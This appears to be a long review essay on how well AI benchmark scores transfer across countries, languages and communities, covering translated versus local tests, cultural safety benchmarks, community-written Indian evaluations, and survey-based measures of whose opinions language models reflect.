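Twenty-nine of the 30 papers used human annotators. Seventeen of those papers gave no information about who the annotators were, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. The few that named a country or region listed the United States, Canada or North America in general. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers. All but one of the benchmarks were only in English, and most of the papers didn't mention this.

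Kraft and colleagues identified the people in the questions by matching their names to entries in Wikidata, a public database. Men outnumbered women in most of the datasets, and by a wide margin in those based on Wikipedia. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained words such as "he" or "man" and 49 contained words such as "she" or "woman". In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, 56% of the place names were the United States. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets that mentioned enough religions to count.

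These counts show what a benchmark covers, but not whether its scores mislead. Naming a child Tom in a word problem doesn't make the sum easier for boys. But if most of a benchmark's questions about places concern the United States, its scores are weak evidence of how well a model knows Bolivia. Kraft and colleagues also couldn't test whether the makers' backgrounds caused the imbalances, because so few papers described the makers.

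### Why translation doesn't make a test local

The usual way to test a model in another language is to translate an English benchmark. Translating a question about the US Supreme Court into Swedish doesn't change its subject, and the translated benchmark leaves out whatever Swedes would have asked instead.

Thellmann and colleagues paired machine-translated MMLU with tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian, and compared how the tests in each pair ranked 29 models. The table shows agreement for four of the seven pairings as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The third column converts tau into the approximate share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order.

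| Local test | Agreement with translated MMLU | Pairs in the same order | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 94% | 5 |
| Norwegian public broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 92% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 91% | 3 |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 75% | 3 |

Models' scores on translated MMLU predicted their scores on exams in subjects taught everywhere very well, but predicted their knowledge of facts about Sweden poorly. Almost all the questions in the Danish test are about Denmark, yet its overall ranking of models is similar to translated MMLU's, because strong models tend to do well on everything. Even so, a Danish ministry that used translated MMLU to pick a shortlist of five models would have got two of them wrong.

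The researchers also tested whether adding the translated score improved their predictions of each model's local score, which were based on the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It improved them reliably in four of the seven pairings, including the Norwegian quiz. The gain was fragile in two, including the Danish exams, and the Swedish facts test showed no clear gain. That test was the only one without multiple-choice options, so its format may explain part of the gap.

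Questions originally written in a language can reveal mistakes that questions translated into it miss. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of this kind, sorted models' wrong answers by type and found that 47% misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, though many of these answers were fluent.

Even a local benchmark can cover too broad a population. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) describes a test about the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples, in which every wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding. Of the 888 wrong options, 292 are based on Western habits such as the nuclear family, 174 on customs of the Yoruba or Hausa, who are also Nigerian, and 166 on stereotypes about Africa as a whole. A single score for Nigeria would hide the difference between a model that knows Igbo customs and one that confuses them with Yoruba ones. A further issue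 is whether local people should write such questions themselves or only check what outsiders have written.

### Safety in ten countries

Safety tests have the same problem, because crimes and taboos differ between countries. South Korean tenants, for example, often pay a very large deposit called *jeonse* instead of monthly rent, and fraudsters exploit it. A test made by translating American questions would not include a request for help with *jeonse* fraud.

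*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,500 test cases, split evenly among the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each country has 450 attacks, which are disguised requests for harmful help, and 100 everyday requests that contain a hidden cultural mistake. In one everyday request, someone in Türkiye plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. AI models drafted the cases, and two native speakers per country chose among them.

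The team tested 37 models: 10 leading international ones and 27 developed for particular countries. An AI grader decided whether each attack had worked and whether each reply had pointed out the cultural problem. These are four of the ten international models, all released by March 2026. Several have since been replaced.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|
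| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks also tended to detect cultural problems, with a correlation of −0.74 between the two columns. But this pattern came largely from three models with publicly available weights. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. The table does show that neither score can replace the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural problems of the ten, yet more than two fifths of the attacks on it succeeded.

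The attack success rate also varied by country, averaging 34.5% in the American set and 57.0% in the Emirati one. For Grok 4.20, it was 3.1% in the American set and 48.2% in the Spanish one, so someone who had seen only the American result would have badly overestimated the model's safety in Spain. Part of the difference may come from the attacks, which differed between countries and may have been more cleverly designed in some. Each country was also tested in only one language, so the test can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

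Among the 27 national models, some low attack rates lacked construct validity as measures of safety. Only 8% of attacks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French model, which makes it look safer than most of the international models, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from proper refusals. Seven of the national models had attack rates below 35%, and four of those gave nonsensical replies more often than they refused. A model that fails to help with fraud because it doesn't understand the request isn't safe in the usual sense.

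### Names, wording and understanding

A reply can look culturally informed because it contains the right names. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese, then picked out cultural details such as Thanksgiving, croissants or a character called Monsieur Léon. An AI grader judged these details most relevant to the culture associated with the language of the request.

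The team then tested how often a simple classifier could tell which language a detail came from. It was right 99% of the time with the original wording, 72% after translation into English, and 56% after the names were also masked. Guessing would give 33%. Much of what made the details recognizably French or Chinese was therefore the wording and the names. The classifier still did better than guessing after both were removed, but the study can't show whether it was picking up on understanding or just another stereotype, such as the croissants. Only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any qualifying details, and three languages are a small sample.

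If a cultural test's grader rewards local references, a model can raise its score by changing Ms. Brown to Monsieur Léon in an American story and leaving the rest as it was.

Models can also have cultural knowledge and not use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models often didn't use suitable units and currency even when they had worked out a user's background. Choi and colleagues similarly found that the ten international models noticed a cultural mistake 83% of the time on average when a short question centred on it, but 50% of the time when the same mistake was a minor detail in a longer task. A quiz about customs would therefore overstate how often models notice such mistakes when users ask for help with a dinner party or a funeral speech.

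### Does mathematics transfer?

An obvious objection is that some abilities, such as recognizing prime numbers, don't depend on culture, so a test of them should apply everywhere without being rebuilt for each population. Much of the evidence supports this. Only about 3% of MMLU's science, technology and mathematics questions needed local knowledge, and translated MMLU ranked models almost exactly as the Swedish entrance and professional exams did.

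I think the objection is right about the answer key, but a score also depends on how well the model handles the question's language. In the *Global MMLU* experiments, models from 2024 did worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Amharic, even on culturally neutral questions. Poor translations may explain some of this, but people writing in those languages would also have gotten worse results.

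Agreement between rankings can hide such a drop. Suppose model A solves 95% of problems in English and 80% in Swahili, while model B solves 90% and 70%. A wins in both languages, so the ranking is the same. But A makes four times as many mistakes in Swahili as in English, so a school in Tanzania that relied on the English score would underestimate how often A makes mistakes in Swahili.

How far a score applies also depends on what "mathematics" means. Wallach and colleagues note that the MATH benchmark is about solving problems, while FrontierMath is about contributing to mathematical research. Neither directly tests whether a model can explain fractions to a ten-year-old, which is what the school might need.

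A fairly simple experiment could show how far mathematical ability transfers. Teachers in several countries would write problems on the same topics at the same level, and skilled translators would put every problem into the other languages. If a model did equally well in every language and on problems from every country, its score would transfer across those populations. If it did worse on the same problems in Swahili, the language would be the cause. If it did worse on Tanzanian problems even in English, the cause would probably be the content, such as units, notation or the local syllabus. A school would still want to see whether the scores predicted mistakes in real lessons.

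### Writing a scope statement

A short statement of what each benchmark's scores cover would make most of these misunderstandings less likely. Bean and colleagues recommend that makers specify the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude. Some makers already do part of this. Kraft and colleagues point to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, whose makers say that it doesn't represent the questions scientists meet in practice.

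A useful statement of how far a score applies should give the population, language, use, date and exclusions. Here is one for the cultural half of XL-SafetyBench, based on what its makers report.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Residents of the ten countries, as two university-educated native speakers per country understand local customs and laws |
| Language | One per country: English, French, German, Spanish, Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish or Arabic |
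| Use | Comparing how often chatbots point out a cultural or legal problem in a single reply to an everyday written request |
| Date | Published in May 2026, with results for models released by March 2026; recent controversies and laws may need updating sooner than old customs |
| Exclusions | Other countries that share a language, regional dialects, long conversations, AI agents that take actions, and conclusions about any single custom |

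A bank in Mexico could see from this that the Spanish-language score comes from Spain, and that the bank would need to run its own test before relying on that score. An Indian hospital whose patients mostly speak Tamil would learn that the score for India covers only Hindi.

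## What changes when communities write and judge the test?

One way to fit a test to a place is to have people who live there write the questions and judge the answers. Three projects have tried this in India, each giving local people different parts of the work. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues had paid workers compare 29 AI models in ten Indian languages. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a larger project from 2025 and 2026 that began with interviews of civil-society groups. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of Indian culture that 261 experts wrote. A fourth project, the website Weval, lets anyone in the world submit a test.

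| | Pariksha | Samiksha | Weval | IndQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | Researchers | Researchers, from interviews with civil-society groups | Each contributor | OpenAI |
| Who wrote the prompts | Karya workers and Microsoft staff | Karya workers | Each contributor | Experts, but OpenAI chose which to keep |
| Who set the criteria | Researchers | Researchers, after the interviews | Each contributor | Experts, separately for each question |
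| Who judged the answers | Karya workers and a model grader | Karya workers, model graders and a few experts | Model graders | A model grader |
| Who controls the result | Microsoft and Karya | Microsoft, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | The contributor, though Weval decides what to list publicly | OpenAI |

Karya is an Indian company that pays people to do data work, many of them on their phones. The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI. It runs Weval and a series of international consultations called Global Dialogues.

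### Pariksha and the average Indian

Watts and colleagues called Pariksha "inclusive and democratic" because its workers "represent the average Indian". The workers saw a question and two anonymous answers on their phones, picked the better answer or marked a tie, and recorded a spoken explanation. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the result.

The claim about the average Indian rests on how Karya recruits. It employs people in every state and concentrates on rural and marginalized communities. Most Indians live in the countryside, so these workers were probably closer to the average than Chatbot Arena's visitors are. But Karya seeks out marginalized people rather than a representative sample, and the team recorded nothing about the workers except that they were native speakers. Without data on their ages, incomes or schooling, nobody can compare them with the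 population or reweight their votes.

A later version of the paper, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), has neither phrase in its title or abstract. It instead makes the weaker claim that, as far as the researchers know, no earlier study had included these communities in evaluating language models, and the recruitment supports this claim much better.

The project's 90,000 human judgements also covered few questions. In the later version, each language had 20: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question was why film stars don't rise in Karnataka's politics as they do in neighbouring states. The total was large because the project compared every pair of models on every question. Twenty Hindi models form 190 pairs, which makes 3,800 comparisons over 20 questions, and three workers judged each one. These repeated comparisons made the ranking on those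 questions more precise, but 200 questions are a small sample of what people in ten language communities might ask.

### Who decided what Samiksha would ask

The Samiksha team interviewed 14 civil-society groups that work on health, law, education or finance. The groups described the questions people bring to them and what makes an answer good or bad. The team condensed these accounts into eight themes per field, such as maternal health or property and inheritance. Karya's workers then wrote questions on each theme, and language experts rejected any that sounded like exam questions.

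This produced 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English. One Kannada speaker, for example, wrote that they had diabetes, disliked the tablets and wanted to control the disease without them. A question on a medical exam would more likely be about which drug to prescribe.

Civil-society groups may not speak for the communities they serve. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe interviews with the groups' representatives in Samiksha's pilot, which covered health questions in three languages. Many of the representatives cautioned that "We cannot speak on behalf of users". Each group had chosen a director, a head of product or a manager of community work to represent it. In the full project, half of the 14 groups had already launched chatbots, so those groups' idea of what people need may have leaned towards what people already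 ask chatbots.

Still, such groups hear about problems that people hide from others. One told the pilot team that women in particular hesitate to discuss their health with their families but are more comfortable asking a chatbot. Workers who know a coordinator will read every question might leave such topics out, so the interviews could fill a gap.

The workers were supposed to supply the personal experience that the groups lacked. Fifteen people wrote the pilot's questions. Eleven were women, all but one had studied beyond high school, and the oldest was 36. This probably affected the content. The theme on old age was about caring for older relatives, and one worker asked how to manage meals in a household where the elderly need separate arrangements. A 75-year-old might have asked how to keep control of their own meals. Hamna and colleagues promised broader recruitment for the full project,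 but its report doesn't give the workers' number, ages or education.

The researchers also influenced the questions through the examples they gave. After reading a sample question about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. A sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit led to a question about papaya. In the full project, the language experts rejected questions based directly on the examples.

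In the pilot, workers also translated and adapted 260 questions from the logs of a working chatbot, and these contained much less detail than the ones workers made up. Real users tend to give details gradually over a conversation, so a model that does well on Samiksha's fuller questions may do worse when someone types only "knee pain".

### How a legally correct answer can fail

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* uses a scenario about domestic violence to explain the purpose of local criteria. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail, but she asks how she can stay safe. The chatbot answers in English, cites a section of India's 2005 law on domestic violence, and tells her she can complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

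The organization considers this answer technically correct. It would pass a test whose answer key required the right law and a next step. But the chatbot doesn't address the woman's main worry, which is whether a complaint could put her husband in jail. It also switches to a language she may read less easily.

The organization offers two better replies. One, modelled on a helpline counsellor in New Delhi, asks whether she would like to talk to someone first and gives the number of a confidential women's helpline. The other, which draws on legal groups in South India, explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her and that this is different from sending him to jail.

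Samiksha's scoring can reflect some of the difference. Workers gave each answer four marks from 1 to 3, and the overall score was the average of those marks.

| Criterion | 3 | 2 | 1 | Possible mark for the legal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No problems | One problem, such as missing details | Two or more | 1 |
| Language | No problems | One problem, such as being hard to understand | Two or more | 2 |
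| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check it | 3 |
| Local knowledge | Complete | Partial | None | 2 |

The marks in the last column are invented. They average 2.0, but the reply would get full marks under an answer key that covered only the law.

The helpline number and the mixture of languages in this example are specific to India, but the reply failed mostly because it didn't address what the woman wanted. A woman in Manchester who asked how to stay safe without having her husband jailed would probably dislike a bare legal citation too. In Samiksha itself, a Malayalam speaker asked what legal protection is available to a woman whose husband or family abuses her, and that person did want a summary of the law. The two improved replies also differ, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't report asking any survivors which they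 would prefer.

### Criteria from the community or from the organizers

In the pilot, workers rated answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and a combination of completeness and conciseness. The researchers derived these criteria from the interviews but lost some of the disagreements in them. One group had found that community health workers like concise answers while patients and their carers prefer longer, more reassuring ones. Another thought a reassuring answer could be useful even if it was slightly misleading, and a third wanted complete and accurate answers with references. A single mark for conciseness can't show which of these people an answer suits.

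The full project's criteria came partly from practical problems in the pilot. Workers who weren't doctors had struggled to judge whether medical answers were true, so the researchers instead asked whether they would trust the answers. This is a more reasonable question for a layperson, but a persuasive false answer can get full marks for trust. The form also has no separate line for safety or kindness, although lack of sympathy was one of the Collective Intelligence Project's main complaints about the legal reply.

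There is still a good argument for common criteria. If every worker applied their own standard, a low mark might reflect the worker more than the answer. The team also let workers use their own judgement by showing them two answers and asking which was better.

### What the workers preferred

Workers evaluated 14 models in both ways, and model graders did the same with similar instructions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5's results show how much the method matters.

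| Judges and method | Top model | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, marking single answers | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last |
| Workers, choosing between two answers | Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | Second |
| Model graders, marking single answers | GPT-5 | First |
| Model graders, choosing between two answers | GPT-5 | First |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that model graders favour something in GPT-5's style. They found a sample of its answers wordy, full of jargon and short on advice suited to India. But the model graders' preference can't be the whole explanation, because Karya's workers also liked GPT-5 when they compared its answers with other models'. Changing the task moved GPT-5 by twelve places even though the workers did the judging both times.

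One possible reason is that the marks for content and language depend on the number of faults. A long answer has more room for them, and two faults are enough for the lowest mark. But someone choosing between two answers may forgive a clumsy sentence in the more useful one. Another possible reason is that the two tasks used different mixes of questions or workers.

The differences in marks were small, with the best model averaging 2.68 and GPT-5 about 0.25 less. Each model received roughly 1,000 ratings or more, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom, but models next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places. In the direct comparisons, workers called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time, a dissatisfaction that a leaderboard reporting only the winners would not show.

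Overall, workers and model graders ranked about 64% of model pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.27). Guessing would give 50%, and with so few models, this much agreement could be due to chance. In Pariksha, tau was much higher for comparisons of two answers, at 0.76. This is probably because Pariksha's models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that could barely write some of the languages, and almost any judge can rank models that differ so much.

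Even in Pariksha, the model grader agreed less with people on questions about local culture. Watts and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the workers and the grader compared two answers, their kappa was 0.55 on health and finance and 0.44 on culture. The workers also agreed less with one another on culture (0.50, compared with 0.57 on health and finance), so some of the drop comes from questions on which local people differ.

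Samiksha's report gives no comparable figure for individual ratings. Two workers judged many of the same answers. Bhat and colleagues say both sets of ratings produced the same top three models but differed more in the middle of the ranking. Ratings in finance differed most. One worker gave an answer about where to apply for a safe home loan high marks for trust and local relevance, and the other gave it low marks.

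The team tried to bring two model graders closer to the workers by showing the graders examples of human ratings. The ranking from the grader based on the Indian model Sarvam-M moved much closer to the workers' ranking, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth. However, the team used only examples on which both workers had fully agreed, so a grader trained this way can learn what the workers have in common but not where they differ.

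The ratings also revealed errors that a translated test would probably miss. Some models answered Bengali speakers as if they lived in Bangladesh. When asked about paying an electricity bill online, one recommended Bangladeshi payment services that are useless in Kolkata. The assumption was understandable, since the researchers hadn't told the models where the user lived and Bengali has more speakers in Bangladesh than in India. Bhat and colleagues suggest that when a question depends on location, a good answer would start by asking where the user is.

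None of this shows how much it mattered that the judges came from these communities. To find out, the team would have had to ask another group, such as Indian professionals in big cities or Hindi speakers abroad, to judge the same answers using the same form. If that group had ranked the models in the same order, Karya's workers would still have contributed the questions, but their judgements would have added little to the ranking.

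### What the experts checked

The Collective Intelligence Project says the team took a representative sample of the workers' evaluations back to experts, who confirmed that the workers' judgements matched their own. But the full report describes only eleven experts from six civil-society groups, who met online to discuss health, education and finance and rated a small set of selected answers, mostly in English. No workshop covered law, the field of the domestic-violence example, and the report doesn't include how often experts and workers agreed.

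The discussions were more useful than the ratings. The health experts didn't want chatbots to suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor about something urgent, because someone afraid of a diagnosis may take the remedy as a reason to wait. An expert from Nagaland, in India's far north-east, said chatbots push young people towards technology courses, while many there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work.

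Samiksha's general form has no place for advice this specific. A rule against home remedies makes sense for a question about chest pain but very little sense for one about dry skin. Such rules have to be written as criteria for individual questions, which Weval and IndQA both have.

### Weval's open door

On Weval, a test is called a blueprint. It contains prompts for the models and a rubric listing what a good reply should include or avoid. Weval stores blueprints in a public repository, and its software runs them on language models on request or at regular intervals. Model graders then check the replies against the rubric.

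For example, a helpline counsellor could turn the domestic-violence message into a blueprint with four criteria: the reply gives a helpline number, explains that a protection order isn't a prison sentence, uses the woman's mixture of languages, and doesn't urge her to confront her husband. If the criteria counted equally, a reply that met three would score 75%. The counsellor wouldn't need to know how to program a benchmark, but would depend on the grader to recognize good Hindi.

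The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* mentions blueprints on mental health and on legal reasoning in particular regions. The organization also says that a small version of Samiksha's process in Sri Lanka produced an evaluation that revealed major gaps in how models perform in smaller countries.

Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design* illustrates such a gap. It examined what chatbots told people about Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections and found that every model gave inaccurate and outdated information about the main candidates, often naming people from past elections. The Election Commission's website had no current list at the time. A benchmark team in California might never think to test for this, though a Sri Lankan journalist could write the test in an afternoon. Someone would have to update the answers before each election.

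A weakness of open platforms is that contributors select themselves, as Arena's voters do. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* invites people with "strong insights and opinions about how AI should behave", and a blueprint may represent one doctor's opinion. Contributors can keep their results private or propose them for public listing, so submitting a test doesn't guarantee it a public audience. An average score across all the blueprints would mostly reflect who had time to write them. The collection is most useful for finding failures that nobody else has looked for.

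### IndQA's experts and its filter

IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, religion, law and sport. For each question, experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, and gave more points to the more important criteria. A model grader checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the share of available points it earns.

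IndQA's question writers include a screenwriter with more than 750 Telugu films, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. They are well placed to decide what counts as a good answer about cinema or temples. It's less clear that such distinguished people can speak for other Indians on everyday life, another of the test's ten areas. IndQA mainly tests what a model knows about India, while Samiksha tests whether Indian workers find the model's advice useful. A model that explains temple architecture well might still give unhelpful advice to the Kannada speaker with diabetes.

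OpenAI, rather than the experts, made the final selection of questions. It tried every question on its strongest models at the time, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some on GPT-5 as well. It kept only those that a majority of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it also removes questions that the models already answered well, however important they may be. A score of 40% therefore doesn't imply that a model fails 60% of the questions Indians ask.

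The filter also distorts comparisons. In a simplified example, experts write 1,000 questions, and two equally good models, A and B, each fail 300, including 150 that both fail.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 1,000 questions | 70% | 70% |
| Score on the 300 questions that A failed | 0% | 50% |

If B belongs to a competitor, the filtered test makes the competitor look far better. OpenAI warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage. Its filter was milder than the one in the example, because a model could pass a question that most of the others failed.

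OpenAI therefore plans to use IndQA mainly to track the progress of its own models. But if B is A's successor, the score still rises from 0% to 50% although B is no better. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA, but part of the improvement over GPT-4o may come from the filter. Comparing two later models that were not used to select the questions would avoid this bias.

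### Comparing tests that differ by design

Local tests are hard to compare with one another because each community asks different questions. OpenAI cautions against comparing IndQA scores across languages for this reason. Samiksha's ratings are also hard to compare across languages. In the direct comparisons, models had higher ratings in Assamese than in any other language, yet many of them got poor marks for their Assamese answers. The ratings depend on how often a model beats the others in the same language, so they can show which model is best in Assamese but not whether any of them answers well.

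For many purposes this doesn't matter. *UPDESH* (2025), which presents a set of training data for Indian languages, copied the pilot's method, collected 4,399 questions and compared versions of its models in 91,982 contests. The goal was to find out which version served Indian users best, so a score from Brazil wouldn't have helped.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026) packages tests of reasoning, social bias, safety and cultural knowledge as shared software, so that other teams can repeat them in the same way. Five fairly small open models tested with it did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian culture, India-specific bias and reasoning in several languages. Two laboratories can use such a package to compare their results on the same Indian test, but it doesn't make results from an Indian test comparable with those from a Ugandan one.

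That comparison may soon matter, since the Collective Intelligence Project says that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka are interested in repeating Samiksha. If a model averaged 2.6 in Brazil and 2.4 in Uganda, it might be worse at helping Ugandans, or the Ugandan questions might be harder, or the Ugandan raters stricter. A small set of shared questions would help separate these explanations. Pariksha came close to this, because its health and finance questions were similar in every language while its cultural questions differed. Raters in both countries could also mark the same hundred answers, carefully translated. If Ugandans marked those 0.2 lower as well, strictness would be a likely explanation for the gap.

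## Can a model be scored against public opinion, and should it match?

The Indian projects collected new judgements from people. It is cheaper to give a model the questions from an existing opinion survey and check whose answers are closest to its own. Good surveys also choose their participants far more carefully than a voting website does.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a widely used test of this kind. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from abortion to automation. Pew's records show the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Catholics and people over 65.

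A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Santurkar and colleagues could give each model a question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter. They compared these probabilities with the share of people who chose each option. A model that gave A 70% and B 30% would match a population in which 70% of people chose A and 30% chose B. The researchers analysed refusals separately and ignored anything else the model might have written.

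*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, an academic survey run in many countries. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models.

### Earth mover's distance

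OpinionQA scores a model by how far its answers are from people's, measured by the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance). Each set of answers is like piles of earth along a scale, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Work is the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels.

Suppose 10% of people answer 1 on a four-point scale, 20% answer 2, 30% answer 3 and 40% answer 4. For a model that always answers 4, all the other answers have to move there:

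0.10 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.0

For a model that always answers 3, the distance is smaller:

0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.8

OpinionQA divides the distance by its largest possible value, which is 3 on this scale, and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all".

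GlobalOpinionQA instead uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of shares overlap and ignores the order of the options. It runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when they don't overlap at all. The two measures can rank models differently by how close they are to the public.

| Model's answers (1/2/3/4) | Earth mover's distance | OpinionQA score | Jensen-Shannon distance |
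|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Always 3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 40/30/20/10%, the reverse of the public | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 25% each | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The model that always answers 3 shows no diversity of opinion, yet it gets a better OpinionQA score than one whose answers are as varied as the public's but lean in the opposite direction. The model that picks at random has the best score on both measures.

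*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the order of the options largely determined models' answers to the main US demographic survey. All the models scored closest to whichever groups had evenly spread answers, so the scores depended more on the groups than on the models. Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the options and reported that their results held, but shuffling doesn't stop random answers from scoring well. In their results, OpenAI's small early model ada was closer than the other eight models to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

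### What the first studies found

The nine models in the OpinionQA study came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are long out of date. All of them were further from the American public than any of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The untuned models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and richer people. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

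One of the newest models tested, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, exaggerating Democrats' support for him. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought their answers somewhat closer to that group's, but they still matched some groups better than others.

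The Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but the shift sometimes reflected a stereotype. For example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

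### Differences between groups, and links between answers

Three studies from 2026 test whether models reproduce more than a population's average answers. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by traits such as age, education and marital status, then asked models to answer four questions as a member of each group.

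Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average earth mover's distance, scaled as in OpinionQA. The median was 0.83, below the 0.85 to 0.92 scored by a baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the overall average answers. Models beat the baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers. The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the real survey's average, which a researcher without a survey wouldn't have. Still, the comparison shows that a model can score 0.83 without capturing any of the differences between groups.

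Da Silva and colleagues separately measured whether models reproduce which groups hold similar views. Suppose pensioners and widowed people give similar answers about religion and students give very different ones. A model might produce differences of the right size but make the pensioners resemble the students. The researchers' structure score measures whether the pairs of groups that are most alike in the survey are also most alike in the model's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and the median was 0.06. Most of the models were fairly small, but the study included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Training models on Mexican survey data moved their average answers closer to Mexico's but didn't make the differences between groups of Mexicans more accurate.

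Opinions on different issues also tend to go together. A model might correctly estimate support for a carbon tax and for gun control but miss that the same groups tend to support both. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other, then compared the pattern of correlations in the model's answers with the pattern in people's.

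Splitting the human respondents into two random halves produced patterns with a correlation of 0.999. A model told to play a member of each group produced a pattern with a correlation of 0.158 with the human one. Versions trained on posts from Reddit forums associated with each group had a correlation of only 0.090, although they were better at matching the answers to individual questions. A developer who looked only at individual questions would therefore have picked the version that was worse at reproducing the human pattern. The study used one small model, Phi-3 Mini, and its ten group averages can't show which opinions go together in the same person.

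In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) compared two small models' answers with those of individual people. Wang gave the models profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey, 685 from each of 30 countries, and asked how each participant would answer 42 questions. When a profile contained only gender, age and birth year, the models' country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve the results.

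Within a country, the typical correlation between the simulated and real answers was below 0.03. People's traits don't predict their opinions very well, but an ordinary statistical model using five demographic traits still reached 0.21. The AI models were mostly answering as an imagined typical citizen.

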